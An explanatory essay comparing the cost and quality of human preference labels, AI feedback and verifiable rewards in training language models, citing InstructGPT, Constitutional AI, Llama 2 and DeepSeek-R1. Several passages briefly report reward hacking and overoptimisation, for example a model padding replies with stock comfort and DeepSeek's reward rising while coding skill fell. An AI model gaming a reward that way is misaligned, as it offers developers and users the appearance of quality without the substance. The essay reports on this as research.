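# Labelling cost and the shift from human preferences to verifiable rewards and AI feedback

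## Three sources of reward and three explanations for the change

A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers build it in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model can finish a sentence but does not reliably answer a question. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns it into an assistant. A growing part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

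In 2022, the scores used in training came indirectly from people whom developers paid to compare outputs. Between 2023 and 2025, developers moved much of this training to judgments made by AI models and to automatic checks on mathematics and code. The high price of human labelling may explain both changes, only the move to AI judgments, or neither.

### How a reward trains a model

Lambert (2026), in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates learning from reward with a thermostat. The thermostat gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials it comes to repeat the switching that earned reward, and so heats a cold room although nobody wrote that rule.

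With a language model, the prompt corresponds to the room's temperature and the output to the switch. The whole output usually gets a single number, the reward. An attempt (known in papers as a rollout) is one output sampled for one task during training.

How does a number change a model? Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled 16 attempts at each question and graded every attempt against its own group:

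advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts receive a reward of 1 and the other 12 receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the words of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failures less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

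Most recipes add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They maximise the average reward minus β times a measure of that drift, where β is a number the developer sets. The penalty matters because rewards are imperfect, and a model that drifts far enough will usually find bad outputs that score well.

A developer can replace one source of reward with another without changing the rest of the training loop.

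### A question with an answer

Take the question: how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly? The answer is 24.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people's judgments of a model's outputs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) how they hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. The contractors' work included ranking the model's outputs. Each ranking can be split into preference labels, which record that a person judged one of two outputs to the same prompt to be better. For the divisor question, a labeller might compare a solution that factorises 360 and reaches 24 with one that lists divisors by hand, misses two and reaches 22. If she checks the solutions, she prefers the one that reaches 24.

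Her labels, along with thousands of others, then train a reward model: a second language model that outputs a score instead of text. The standard fitting rule puts the probability that a labeller prefers output A to output B at

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so a lead of 1.2 points amounts to a prediction that labellers will choose A about 77% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions match the labels as closely as possible. From then on the reward model can score unlimited new outputs with nobody in the room. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts to train their reward models, and ran the reinforcement learning itself on 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all.

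However, the reward model doesn't store the answer to the divisor question. It scores a solution by how much the text looks like text that labellers liked, so a tidy solution ending in 22 can outscore a messy one that correctly ends in 24. The labels also become outdated. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that as training changes the language model, its outputs look less and less like those used to train the reward model. The developer can then collect new labels or accept a worse reward.

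AI feedback (called RLAIF when used for reinforcement learning) gives the labeller's task to a language model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic showed a model a conversation, two possible replies and a written principle, and asked which reply fitted the principle better. One principle asked for the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They then trained a reward model in the usual way, using AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model, having a language model rate each output from 1 to 10 during training instead.

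A capable AI judge can work out the divisors of 360 itself and will probably get this one right. On a problem it cannot solve, it has to rely mostly on how the solution looks, much as a tired labeller does. The difference between RLHF and AI feedback is smaller than the names suggest. As Bai and colleagues note, the reward in RLHF already comes from a model rather than from a person watching. AI feedback removes the human labels used to train that model.

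A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check instead of a judgment. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training in which the model earns a reward only if its output is verified as correct. For the divisor question, the prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box. A short program reads the box, compares it with the answer key, and returns 1 for 24 and 0 for anything else. For code, the program runs the output against a set of tests. The program does not check the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns the full reward. People are still involved here too, because someone had to write the question and work out the answer.

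### A question without one

Now ask for a letter of condolence to a colleague whose father has died.

Labellers can compare two such letters, though they will disagree more than they did about divisors because some people want warmth and others want brevity. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing a good one. A reward model can learn from the labellers' comparisons. An AI judge can also compare the letters, given a principle about tact.

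Both rewards are open to overoptimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls. When Bai and colleagues trained a model too long against their reward, it began to add stock comfort to its replies to hostile prompts, telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

A program can check that the letter has fewer than 200 words and names the father. Lambert and colleagues rewarded this kind of precise instruction-following. But a letter can pass every such test and still be cruel, and no answer key exists for the qualities these tests miss. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that dependable rewards are difficult to construct for writing in general.

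When RLHF took hold, people's requests to these systems were also more like the letter than the divisor question. Among the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected, 45.6% were open-ended generation and 11.2% were brainstorming, while classification and closed question-answering together made up about 6%. So verifiable rewards could never have replaced preference labels across the same range of tasks.

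### When it happened

Ouyang and colleagues published the InstructGPT recipe in March 2022, and Bai and colleagues published Constitutional AI that December. Lee and colleagues first circulated their comparison of AI and human labels in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and Lambert and colleagues released Tülu 3 that November. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and R1 made verifiable rewards famous. As reasoning models became coding agents, developers began using the method in RL environments, which are software settings, such as a code repository or a copy of a website, where a model attempts longer tasks.

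In 2022 and 2023, researchers were already rewarding language models for answers verified as correct. Lambert describes several of these projects, including STaR (the "self-taught reasoner"), and says that the early methods either did not scale as far as R1's or improved mathematical skill but worsened general performance. A reward that needed no preference labels was therefore available about two years before it became standard in published recipes. Unless labels became much more expensive in the meantime, their price alone cannot explain the timing of the change.

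The older sources also remained in use. In the last stage of R1's reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues kept programmed checks for reasoning and used reward models for general requests. They trained their helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs that another DeepSeek model had judged, so one training run combined AI feedback with verifiable rewards.

### Cost, capability and scalability

Each of the three explanations is really a claim about what developers would have done if things had been different.

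The cost explanation is that human labels were too expensive. It implies that if the same labels had cost a tenth as much, developers would have kept buying them, and the change would have come later or stayed small.

On the capability explanation, the new rewards trained better models. A developer with a free supply of ordinary human labels would have switched anyway.

The scalability explanation is that training needed more human judgment, faster and more reliable, than developers could buy at any realistic price. A bigger budget would have bought more labels, but they would have arrived after the model had changed, or come from people who could not tell a valid proof from a flawed one.

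Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero, R1's forerunner, for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Under RLHF, people would not have to grade that quantity of attempts one by one, because a reward model could score them all. The scalability claim is that these scores would at some point stop tracking quality, and that no feasible supply of new labels would correct them.

All three explanations can be partly true, and how much each one contributes can differ between AI feedback and verifiable rewards. If AI labels produce models about as good as human labels do, for much less money, that would favour cost as the explanation for the shift to AI feedback, but it would not be evidence about the shift to verifiable rewards.

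| Evidence | If cost drove the change | If capability drove it | If scalability drove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Developers cite the price of labels, or the savings | Developers cite better results than human labels gave | Developers cite slow collection, too few competent judges, or reward models that fail in long training |
| Who moved first | Groups with small data budgets | Groups competing for the best results, whatever their budget | Groups with the longest training runs, which outgrow their labels soonest |
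| Which domains came first | Those where the substitute saves most per label | Those where the new reward improves results most | Those where people judge too slowly or too unreliably and a substitute does not |
| Total spending on human work afterwards | Falls, unless training grows faster than unit costs drop | Need not fall, and rises if human work makes the new rewards better | Moves from bulk comparisons to scarce experts, and the total can go either way |

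Some of these predictions coincide, and there the evidence cannot separate the explanations.

Cost and scalability are the hardest explanations to separate in stated reasons, because writers use "expensive" and "does not scale" almost interchangeably. Lee and colleagues begin their abstract with the expense of preference labels and end it with the "scalability limitations of RLHF". A complaint can be treated as one about cost if a larger budget would have solved the problem the developer describes.

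Capability and scalability run together over reliability. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning because such models are prone to reward hacking, in which the trained model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. That is a complaint about reliability. It is equally an account of why programmed checks train better models, and it would be silly to insist on filing it under only one heading. (They also mention the computing needed to retrain reward models. That is a cost, but not a cost of human labels.)

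Who switched first is a better test of the cost explanation. Lambert recalls that open research groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. If price was decisive, groups like those should have switched first. If rich companies did instead, that would count against the cost explanation but would not favor either of the other two, because the companies with the most money also run the longest training and compete hardest on results. Publication dates are also a poor guide to adoption, since a company can use a method long before it says so.

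All three explanations predict that developers would use verifiable rewards in mathematics and code first, so the fact that they did gives almost no reason to prefer one explanation. Many of the problems already had answer keys, so the reward was cheap. Checking against a key is close to exact, which helps to train a better model. It is also much faster than a person and can be run on any number of attempts. Fields without a programmed check, such as medicine, law and prose, are more informative, because they can show whether developers adopted AI judges as soon as the judges were cheap or waited until they were good.

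A large fall in what developers spend on human work would fit the cost explanation well, but it would also be compatible with the capability and scalability explanations. A rise would count against the cost explanation without ruling it out, because people often spend more in total on something when its unit price falls. It would count against it much more strongly if developers were also paying higher hourly rates than before, since buyers trying to avoid expensive labour do not usually seek out more expensive labour. Even that pattern would not favour capability over scalability, or the reverse.

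## What human preference labels cost

A preference label costs from about 30 cents to more than ten dollars, depending on how much the labeller has to read and know. *HRLAIF* (2024), a paper on AI labelling, gives a human price of ¥6.3 (a little under 90 US cents) for a pair of outputs that three annotators each judge, or about 30 cents a judgment. Lee and colleagues estimated $0.67 per label for short texts, at a rate of $0.11 for every 50 words. Lambert puts the 2026 price at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 for a prompt.

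Labels cost more when they require expertise. Goldman (2024) reported in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* that companies were hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists to label data. Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up Otherside AI, told her that the data needed had gone from middle-school to expert level within a couple of years. CareYaya, a platform for carers of older people, said its labelling costs had risen 40% in a year because it needed gerontologists and dementia specialists. These firms were adapting models to narrow fields, and their labelling included more than preference labels, so their figures suggest that expertise raises the cost of preference labels but don't show by how much.

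A buyer can also get several comparisons out of one reading. Ouyang and colleagues asked each InstructGPT labeller to rank between four and nine outputs to the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons and requires reading nine texts, whereas 36 separate pairs would require reading 72. But the information in those 36 comparisons overlaps heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by keeping each prompt's comparisons together in training, but a label from a ranking is still worth less than one on a new prompt, so two quoted prices per label may not be comparable.

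### How a developer buys labels

Few buyers of human preference labels have publicly described buying them. The fullest account is *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook by Lambert, who had commissioned human data while at the AI company Hugging Face.

The developer first needs a vendor, such as Scale AI, that recruits and manages labellers. Vendors have had more demand than their workers could meet, so they favour well-known customers and those with large budgets, and a new customer may have to wait. They often discount the first batches to win the customer. According to Lambert, some vendors did not deliver what they had agreed until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

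The developer and vendor then agree on the instructions, a long document of priorities and corner cases that outsiders rarely see. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT and later deleted them, but Lambert's *Lecture 8* links to a copy he recovered. Labellers who can judge mathematics or code have to be booked weeks ahead. If the developer then finds that its model won't be ready, it can't simply postpone, because the vendor has already promised the labellers' time to another client.

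Vendors deliver labels in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. Lambert gives the example of a contract of about $500,000, which he describes as a smaller one. Vendor and buyer spend the first weeks working out what good data would look like, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model. If they aren't, the vendor still delivers the remaining batches, which compare outputs from a model the team no longer trusts. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

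Discarding labels raises the cost of the ones the developer keeps. If the six batches are equal in size and the developer discards the first two, each remaining label costs $1.50 rather than the $1 on the invoice. Developers also pay for labels that they discard as uninformative. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) points out that Anthropic, in its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, kept a comparison only when the labeller expressed more than the weakest available preference.

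### Labels that go out of date

Even good labels lose value as the model changes, because the best ones are on-policy, meaning that people labelled outputs from the model being trained or a close predecessor.

Meta's chat model Llama 2 is the best-documented case. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the model on them. Annotators wrote a prompt, read replies from two variants of the model, chose one, and marked how much better it was. The new labels improved the reward model, which in turn improved the chat model, but the chat model's outputs then no longer resembled those in the labelled data. Reward-model accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar outputs, so Meta gathered labels on the latest model before each round of tuning. The first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356. The last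 three batches made up 45% of the total.

At $0.67 each, Meta's labels would cost about $950,000. But that price was for shorter texts than Meta's dialogues. An average example had about 800 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or some 600 words. At $0.11 per 50 words, each label would cost about $1.30, and the full set about $1.9 million. At $10 a label, the total would be $14 million.

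The later labels were also worse value. Average length rose from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last, so labellers had nearly twice as much to read. As the model improved, the two replies also became harder to tell apart, and annotators marked more pairs as "negligibly better" or unsure. On helpfulness pairs, Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when one reply was marked "significantly better", but 54.7% of the time when the pair was marked "negligibly better" or unsure, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

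However, *Llama 2* reports that reward-model accuracy was still rising with the amount of data when Meta stopped collecting preference labels. The paper also recommends reinforcement learning from preferences for its "cost and time effectiveness" compared with paying people to write example answers. Meta stopped collecting those after 27,540 because the model's own answers were often as good. So in mid-2023 one of the largest buyers of preference labels regarded them as the economical choice, which is evidence against the view that price alone drove developers away from them.

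Collecting the labels took 14 weeks, while the reinforcement learning that followed took 18 to 37 hours for the largest model (200 to 400 iterations at about 330 seconds each). Hiring more annotators makes each batch bigger, as Meta found, but it doesn't remove the wait, because annotators can't compare the next model's responses until that model exists. A year later, Meta was still on a weekly cycle, updating the pool of competing models it used to collect preference data on images (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

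### Labellers who disagree

Money had less effect on whether labellers agreed with one another. Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task, and answered questions in a shared chat room. These labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The test looked for people who were sensitive to different groups' preferences and good at spotting harmful outputs, so perhaps there was little reason to expect it to increase agreement. The researchers considered both rates quite high, noting that in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers had agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

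A small calculation shows what such a rate implies. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each labeller finds it with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

and an agreement rate of 72.6% makes *p* about 84%. Roughly one label in six is wrong. If the developer pays three people to judge each pair and goes with the majority, accuracy rises to about 93%, and the price triples.

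This reading is optimistic because it treats all disagreement as error. When labellers disagree over a letter of condolence, some of the disagreement is about what makes a good letter. A developer can pay for a more precise estimate of what most labellers prefer, but spending more won't make the labellers agree.

Reward models trained on human preference labels predict a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time.

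How much raters agree depends heavily on the question. Meta measured agreement among the people who evaluated its finished models, using Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On helpfulness, *Llama 2* reports values between 0.37 and 0.55, with the lowest where the two models were about equally good. On safety, where raters applied a written definition of a violation, the values ran from 0.70 to 0.95. Part of that gap arises because agreement was highest where violations were rare, and raters easily agree that a harmless reply is harmless. Lee and colleagues found agreement of 0.6 to 0.7 on a different scale, Kendall's W, which measures how closely several people's rankings match. These statistics can't be converted into one another, but none of them shows the complete agreement expected if raters were simply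 reporting a fact.

### The cost of scoring one attempt

So far the price has been per label. What matters for reinforcement learning is the price per attempt, and under RLHF the two can be very far apart, since one set of labels can serve any number of attempts:

cost per attempt = (labels × price per label) / attempts scored + cost of running the reward model

DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from programmed checks and needed no preference labels. It is a good test case for estimating what human feedback would have cost in a run of the same length (10,400 steps and about 5.3 million attempts), because *DeepSeek-R1* gives its settings and computing cost.

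If a person had judged every attempt at $0.67, the bill would have been about $3.6 million. Even that is too low, because $0.67 pays for reading about 300 words and reasoning models write far more. In the examples that DeepSeek later collected to train R1, solutions to mathematics problems averaged about 6,100 tokens and those to coding problems about 7,400, which is very roughly 5,000 words. At $0.11 per 50 words, reading one such output costs $11, and reading 5.3 million of them costs $59 million. (R1-Zero's outputs were shorter early in training, so the true figure would be lower.)

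But RLHF has never required people to judge every attempt. Another model judged the 66,000 pairs used to train R1's helpfulness reward model. At $0.67 each, human labels for those pairs would have cost about $44,000, which is less than a cent per attempt when spread over 5.3 million attempts.

The table adds some less favourable assumptions. It leaves out the cost of running the reward model.

| How people supply the reward | Total for 5.3 million attempts | Per attempt |
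|---|---|---|
| Judge every attempt, at $0.67 | $3.6 million | $0.67 |
| Read every attempt, at 5,000 words | $59 million | $11 |
| Label 66,000 pairs once, at $0.67 | $44,000 | $0.008 |
| Label 66,000 pairs once, at $10 | $660,000 | $0.12 |
| Label 66,000 pairs once, reading two 5,000-word outputs for each | $1.5 million | $0.27 |
| Label 66,000 new pairs every 400 steps, at $0.67 | $1.1 million | $0.22 |
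| Label 66,000 new pairs every 400 steps, at $10 | $17 million | $3.20 |
| *For comparison: R1-Zero's computing* | *$202,000* | *$0.04* |

The computing figure comes from the paper's supplement. DeepSeek used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours and assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each. Training R1 itself added $82,000, and preparing its supervised training data added $10,000, for a total of $294,000. The total covers only chip time and excludes training the base model, earlier experiments on a smaller model, and the wages of the annotators who rewrote and checked reasoning traces for R1.

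R1-Zero's computing cost, about four cents per attempt, also gives a rough ceiling for the last term in the formula, the cost of running the reward model. R1's helpfulness reward model shared R1's architecture, so it was about as large as reward models get. Scoring a finished output takes one pass over the text, while generating it takes a pass for every token, and the developer then has to train on it as well. Running a reward model of the same size should therefore add only a fraction of the four cents.

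Buying one set of ordinary labels would therefore have cost less than a quarter of what DeepSeek spent on computing for R1-Zero. Reward models had already made human feedback cheap for each attempt they scored, years before anyone replaced them with checkers. If cost explains the move away from human labels, developers must have had to keep buying new ones, hire experts to make them, or pay several times over for labels they could trust.

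The 400 steps in the table come from R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the developers used the preference-based reward for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because more training against it could lead to reward hacking. In one documented run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. Fresh preference labels might have helped, though DeepSeek does not report trying them. If each new set had helped for 400 steps, a run as long as R1-Zero's would have needed 26 sets, and at $0.67 a label these would have cost nearly six times as much as the computing.

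A rich developer could pay the $1.1 million, but waiting for labels would also slow training. R1-Zero completed 400 steps in under eight hours, and label vendors deliver weekly, so 26 rounds of labelling would have stretched an eight-day run to six months. On these assumptions, the delay looks like a bigger obstacle than the price. It belongs to the scalability explanation, because a larger budget does little to shorten it.

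Reward models make feedback cheap only when they score many attempts. For Llama 2, the 200 to 400 iterations of 512 attempts came to between about 100,000 and 200,000 attempts for each model, far fewer than the 1.4 million labels. Dividing the $950,000 estimate by those attempts gives between $4.60 and $9.30 per attempt, more than the $0.67 it would have cost to have a person judge each one. This overstates Meta's cost per attempt, because models of different sizes shared the labels and the reward models also scored many outputs in rejection sampling, where the developer samples several answers to a prompt and trains on the best. Rejection sampling was the only procedure Meta used until the fourth version of the model. Even so, labels could easily be the larger expense in the short runs of 2023, and longer runs spread the cost of a given set of labels over more attempts. On price alone, the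 pressure to give up human labels should have eased as training runs grew, unless the need for fresh labels grew with them.

The calculation is different for small groups, because they may not be able to buy just $44,000 worth of good labels. Lambert's "smaller" contract, at $500,000, costs more than all of R1's reported computing. He also says that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model instead of human data, which is so expensive and difficult to manage.

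### What an answer key saves

People could have scored R1-Zero's attempts much more cheaply with an answer key. To mark the question about the divisors of 360, they would only need to check whether the box contains 24. That takes a few seconds and doesn't require following the factorisation or even knowing what a divisor is.

*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) studied whether a model's internal states reveal early on that its answer will be right. The researchers paid master's students in science and engineering €16 an hour to mark a language model's solutions to mathematics problems against reference answers. If a student needed ten seconds per answer, each check would cost about €0.04, and checking 5.3 million attempts would cost about €240,000. That is roughly a fifteenth of the $3.6 million it would cost to judge the attempts at $0.67 each, even with people still doing all the checking.

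The answer key would also make the work feasible to staff. R1-Zero produced about 27,000 attempts an hour. At 5,000 words per attempt and 250 words a minute, reading them in full would have occupied about 9,000 people around the clock. If checking each attempt against the key took ten seconds, 75 people could have kept up. In practice, a short program would do the matching, but it would remove only the last and smallest part of the cost, and it would still need the key.

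The answer key also seems to reduce disagreement. In the same study, students and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, marked the same 1,000 solutions, and their marks matched between 90.9% and 94.8% of the time, depending on the problem set. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time. The gap shouldn't be taken as a measurement of the key's effect, because the tasks differ and only the InstructGPT figure compares people with other people. Still, a gap is what one would expect if most of the difficulty in judging a solution comes from not knowing the answer. *Knowing Before Saying* still advises caution about the remaining disagreement.

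An answer key also doesn't go out of date the way preference labels do. The number of divisors of 360 won't change with the next model, so a developer who has paid for that answer once can reuse it in every later run, at least until the question becomes too easy to teach the model anything.

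## Replacing the labeller with an AI model

Some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no answer key, but a language model can compare two responses for far less than a person charges. In 2023 an AI preference label already cost about a tenth as much as a human one. It is harder to establish whether AI labels train equally good models, and this depends on the task and on how capable the judging model is.

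### From a prompt to a reward

Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2, a family of Google models in several sizes, as their judge. To compare two summaries of a Reddit post, they wrote a prompt that describes what makes a good summary, gives the post and both candidates, and ends with "Preferred Summary=". They took the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to 1.

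The researchers' best prompt for summaries had the judge write out its reasoning first. They then added this reasoning to the prompt and read off the probabilities. With this method, the judge agreed with human labellers on 78.0% of pairs, up from 76.1% when it was simply asked to pick the better summary. Adding worked examples of good labelling didn't help, and with eight examples agreement fell to 69.8%.

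Judges also tend to favour one position, regardless of which summary is in it. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, usually the first. The smallest did so for 56%, almost always picking the second. The researchers therefore asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If a judge gives a probability of 0.8 to whichever summary comes first, summary A gets 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other. The average is 0.5, so the label records a tie instead of a false preference. If A gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the average is 0.75, so the label still favours A.

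An average kept as a fraction is called a soft label. A reward model trained on soft labels learns how clear each win was as well as which output won. Under the usual fitting rule, a label of *q* pulls the gap between the two scores towards

log(q / (1 − q))

so 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 points and 0.55 to only 0.2. A hard label, which records just the winner, keeps pushing the scores apart however close the contest was.

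Lee and colleagues also skipped the reward model and trained directly on the judge's ratings from 1 to 10. They scored each output by averaging the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge puts 20% on a 6, 50% on a 7 and 30% on an 8, the output scores 7.1. With the smallest PaLM 2 as judge for both methods, people preferred the summaries from direct scoring to those from ordinary AI feedback 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length. One likely reason is that the judge, unlike a reward model, does not go out of date as training proceeds.

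Direct scoring removes the wait for new labels that slowed Meta's work on Llama 2, but the judge has to process every attempt. In 2023 OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input to GPT-4, then its strongest model. At that price, judging a 6,100-token solution to a mathematics problem would have cost about 18 cents, and judging 5.3 million of them, as many as R1-Zero produced in training, would have cost about $970,000. That is nearly five times what DeepSeek spent on computing for the training run. A reward model or a small in-house judge would have been much cheaper.

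### The two stages of Constitutional AI

Anthropic's Constitutional AI begins with a stage that involves no reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues took an assistant that they had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It typically complied. They then told it to criticise its own reply in the light of a written principle, and to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. They did this four times for each prompt, drawing at random from a list of 16 principles. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the rewritten replies, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. (The criticism turned out to matter less than one might expect. It was often inaccurate, and large models rewrote their replies about as well without it.)

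Reinforcement learning could then start from a model that already gave mostly acceptable replies. In this second stage, an AI judge compared pairs of the fine-tuned model's replies, using a randomly drawn principle for each comparison. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. But when the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%. The researchers clamped them to between 40% and 60%, so that no single label could push the gap between two replies' scores beyond about 0.4 points. Without that limit, the trained model's replies became more extreme.

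People still did much of the work. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so 43% of its labels were human. People also wrote the principles, the sample judgments in the judge's prompt, and 42,496 of the prompts used to provoke harmful responses; a model generated the other 140,335. When the researchers wanted the judge to reason before choosing, they used the helpful assistant from the first stage. That assistant had learned from human preference labels, so its AI labels depended partly on human ones.

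Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than a model trained on human labels for both qualities. This is not a clean comparison of AI and human labellers, because the human harmlessness labels were collected under older instructions than those used in the tests. Anthropic had originally asked workers simply to choose the more harmless reply, and they had often chosen evasive ones. For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer replies that explained their objections. Updating the human labels would have meant collecting new ones, whereas the researchers could change the AI labels by rewriting a principle. Anthropic gave this saving of time as one of its reasons for the method.

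### What an AI label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated what it costs to have an AI model or a person label one pair of Reddit summaries. The model judged each pair twice, each time reading a prompt that averaged 830 tokens and writing about 61 tokens of reasoning. At GPT-4's prices of $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written, a label costs about $0.06. A person would have to read 304 words at $0.11 per 50 words, or about $0.67 per label.

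AI label = 2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057, or about $0.06

Human label = 304 × $0.11 / 50 = $0.67

A human label costs 11 to 12 times as much as an AI label, which the researchers report as "over 10x". Both prices are based on advertised rates, not on what the researchers paid. PaLM 2 did the labelling, but they priced it at OpenAI's public rates for GPT-4. For the human price, they took the midpoint of a range that Google Cloud advertised for classifying text.

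The researchers acknowledge that the estimate leaves out the training of annotators, the higher price of experts, and the setup of the AI labelling. Counting the first two would widen the gap, while counting the third would narrow it. The estimate also omits the human labels used to choose a good prompt, and counting those would narrow the gap further. The researchers checked the judge against 3,000 to 4,000 existing human labels for each task, which would have cost between $2,000 and $2,700 at $0.67 each. Spread over the 92,000 summary pairs, that adds two or three cents to the six-cent cost of each AI label.

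AI labelling has a bigger cost advantage on longer texts, because much of the 830-token prompt is instructions that stay the same length. Each additional 1,000 words costs $2.20 for a person to read and about $0.08 for GPT-4 to read twice, a ratio of 27.

Other published ratios are higher. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator that lets researchers test training methods without hiring labellers. Its 13 judges, made from different OpenAI models and prompts, compare answers to everyday instructions. The abstract reports a cost 50 times lower than that of human labelling, while the introduction reports one 45 times lower.

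| Source and date | Task | AI label | Human label | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | Two summaries of a Reddit post, judged in both orders | $0.06, at GPT-4's public rates | $0.67, at Google Cloud's rate | Over 10 |
| Dubois and colleagues, 2023 | Two answers to a short instruction | $0.006, from a pool of OpenAI models | $0.27 to $0.30, implied by the ratio | 45 or 50 |
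| Lambert, 2026 | Preference data in general | Under $0.01, with a model such as GPT-4o | $1 or more, sometimes above $10 | Over 100, and over 1,000 at the top price (implied) |

The two estimates from 2023 differ mainly in the price of the AI label. Dubois and colleagues paid a tenth as much per AI label as in the other estimate, partly because they sent comparisons to the judges in batches. Their price per human label was a little under half the other. The 2026 prices are only order-of-magnitude estimates, and GPT-4o was two years old by then. The tasks also differ, so the table can't show exactly how fast the gap has grown. Lambert expects it to keep growing, because human labour costs about the same each year while AI judgment of a given quality gets cheaper. Liu, Shi and Sun describe UltraFeedback, a large public dataset of AI preference labels, as a cheaper source than human labelling,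 but don't say how much cheaper.

Anthropic's 182,831 harmlessness labels would have cost about $122,000 from people at $0.67 each and $11,000 from a model at $0.06 each, a saving of $111,000. A university group might have had to abandon the project at the higher price, and Lambert says that cheap AI labels opened these methods to people who previously couldn't afford them. The saving is a much weaker reason to change methods for a company that trains its own large models.

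### Whether quality held

Lee and colleagues also ran the best-known test of quality. They trained small PaLM 2 models on three tasks (summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue), once with existing human labels and once with labels from the largest PaLM 2. Human evaluators compared the outputs in about 2,000 sets, with three people judging each set.

| Comparison | As judged | Corrected for length |
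|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels preferred to the starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels preferred to the starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI labels preferred to the starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human labels preferred to the starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI labels preferred to human labels | 52% | 50% |
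| Harmless replies: starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless replies: AI labels | 88% | 91% |

The length correction matters because evaluators tend to favour longer outputs, and both trained models wrote summaries about a fifth longer than the starting model's. The researchers fitted a curve that predicts the chance of winning from the ratio of the two lengths, and used its prediction for equal lengths. This removed more than half of the improvement in summaries for both AI and human labels, but the two kinds of label still performed about equally well.

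A developer therefore lost little or nothing by buying the cheaper AI labels for summaries and helpful dialogue, as the cost explanation requires. For harmlessness, the AI labels gave better results, so a developer might have chosen them even at the same price. However, a test of this size can miss a difference of a few points. The trained models were also small, produced short outputs, and had the advantage of labels from a much larger model.

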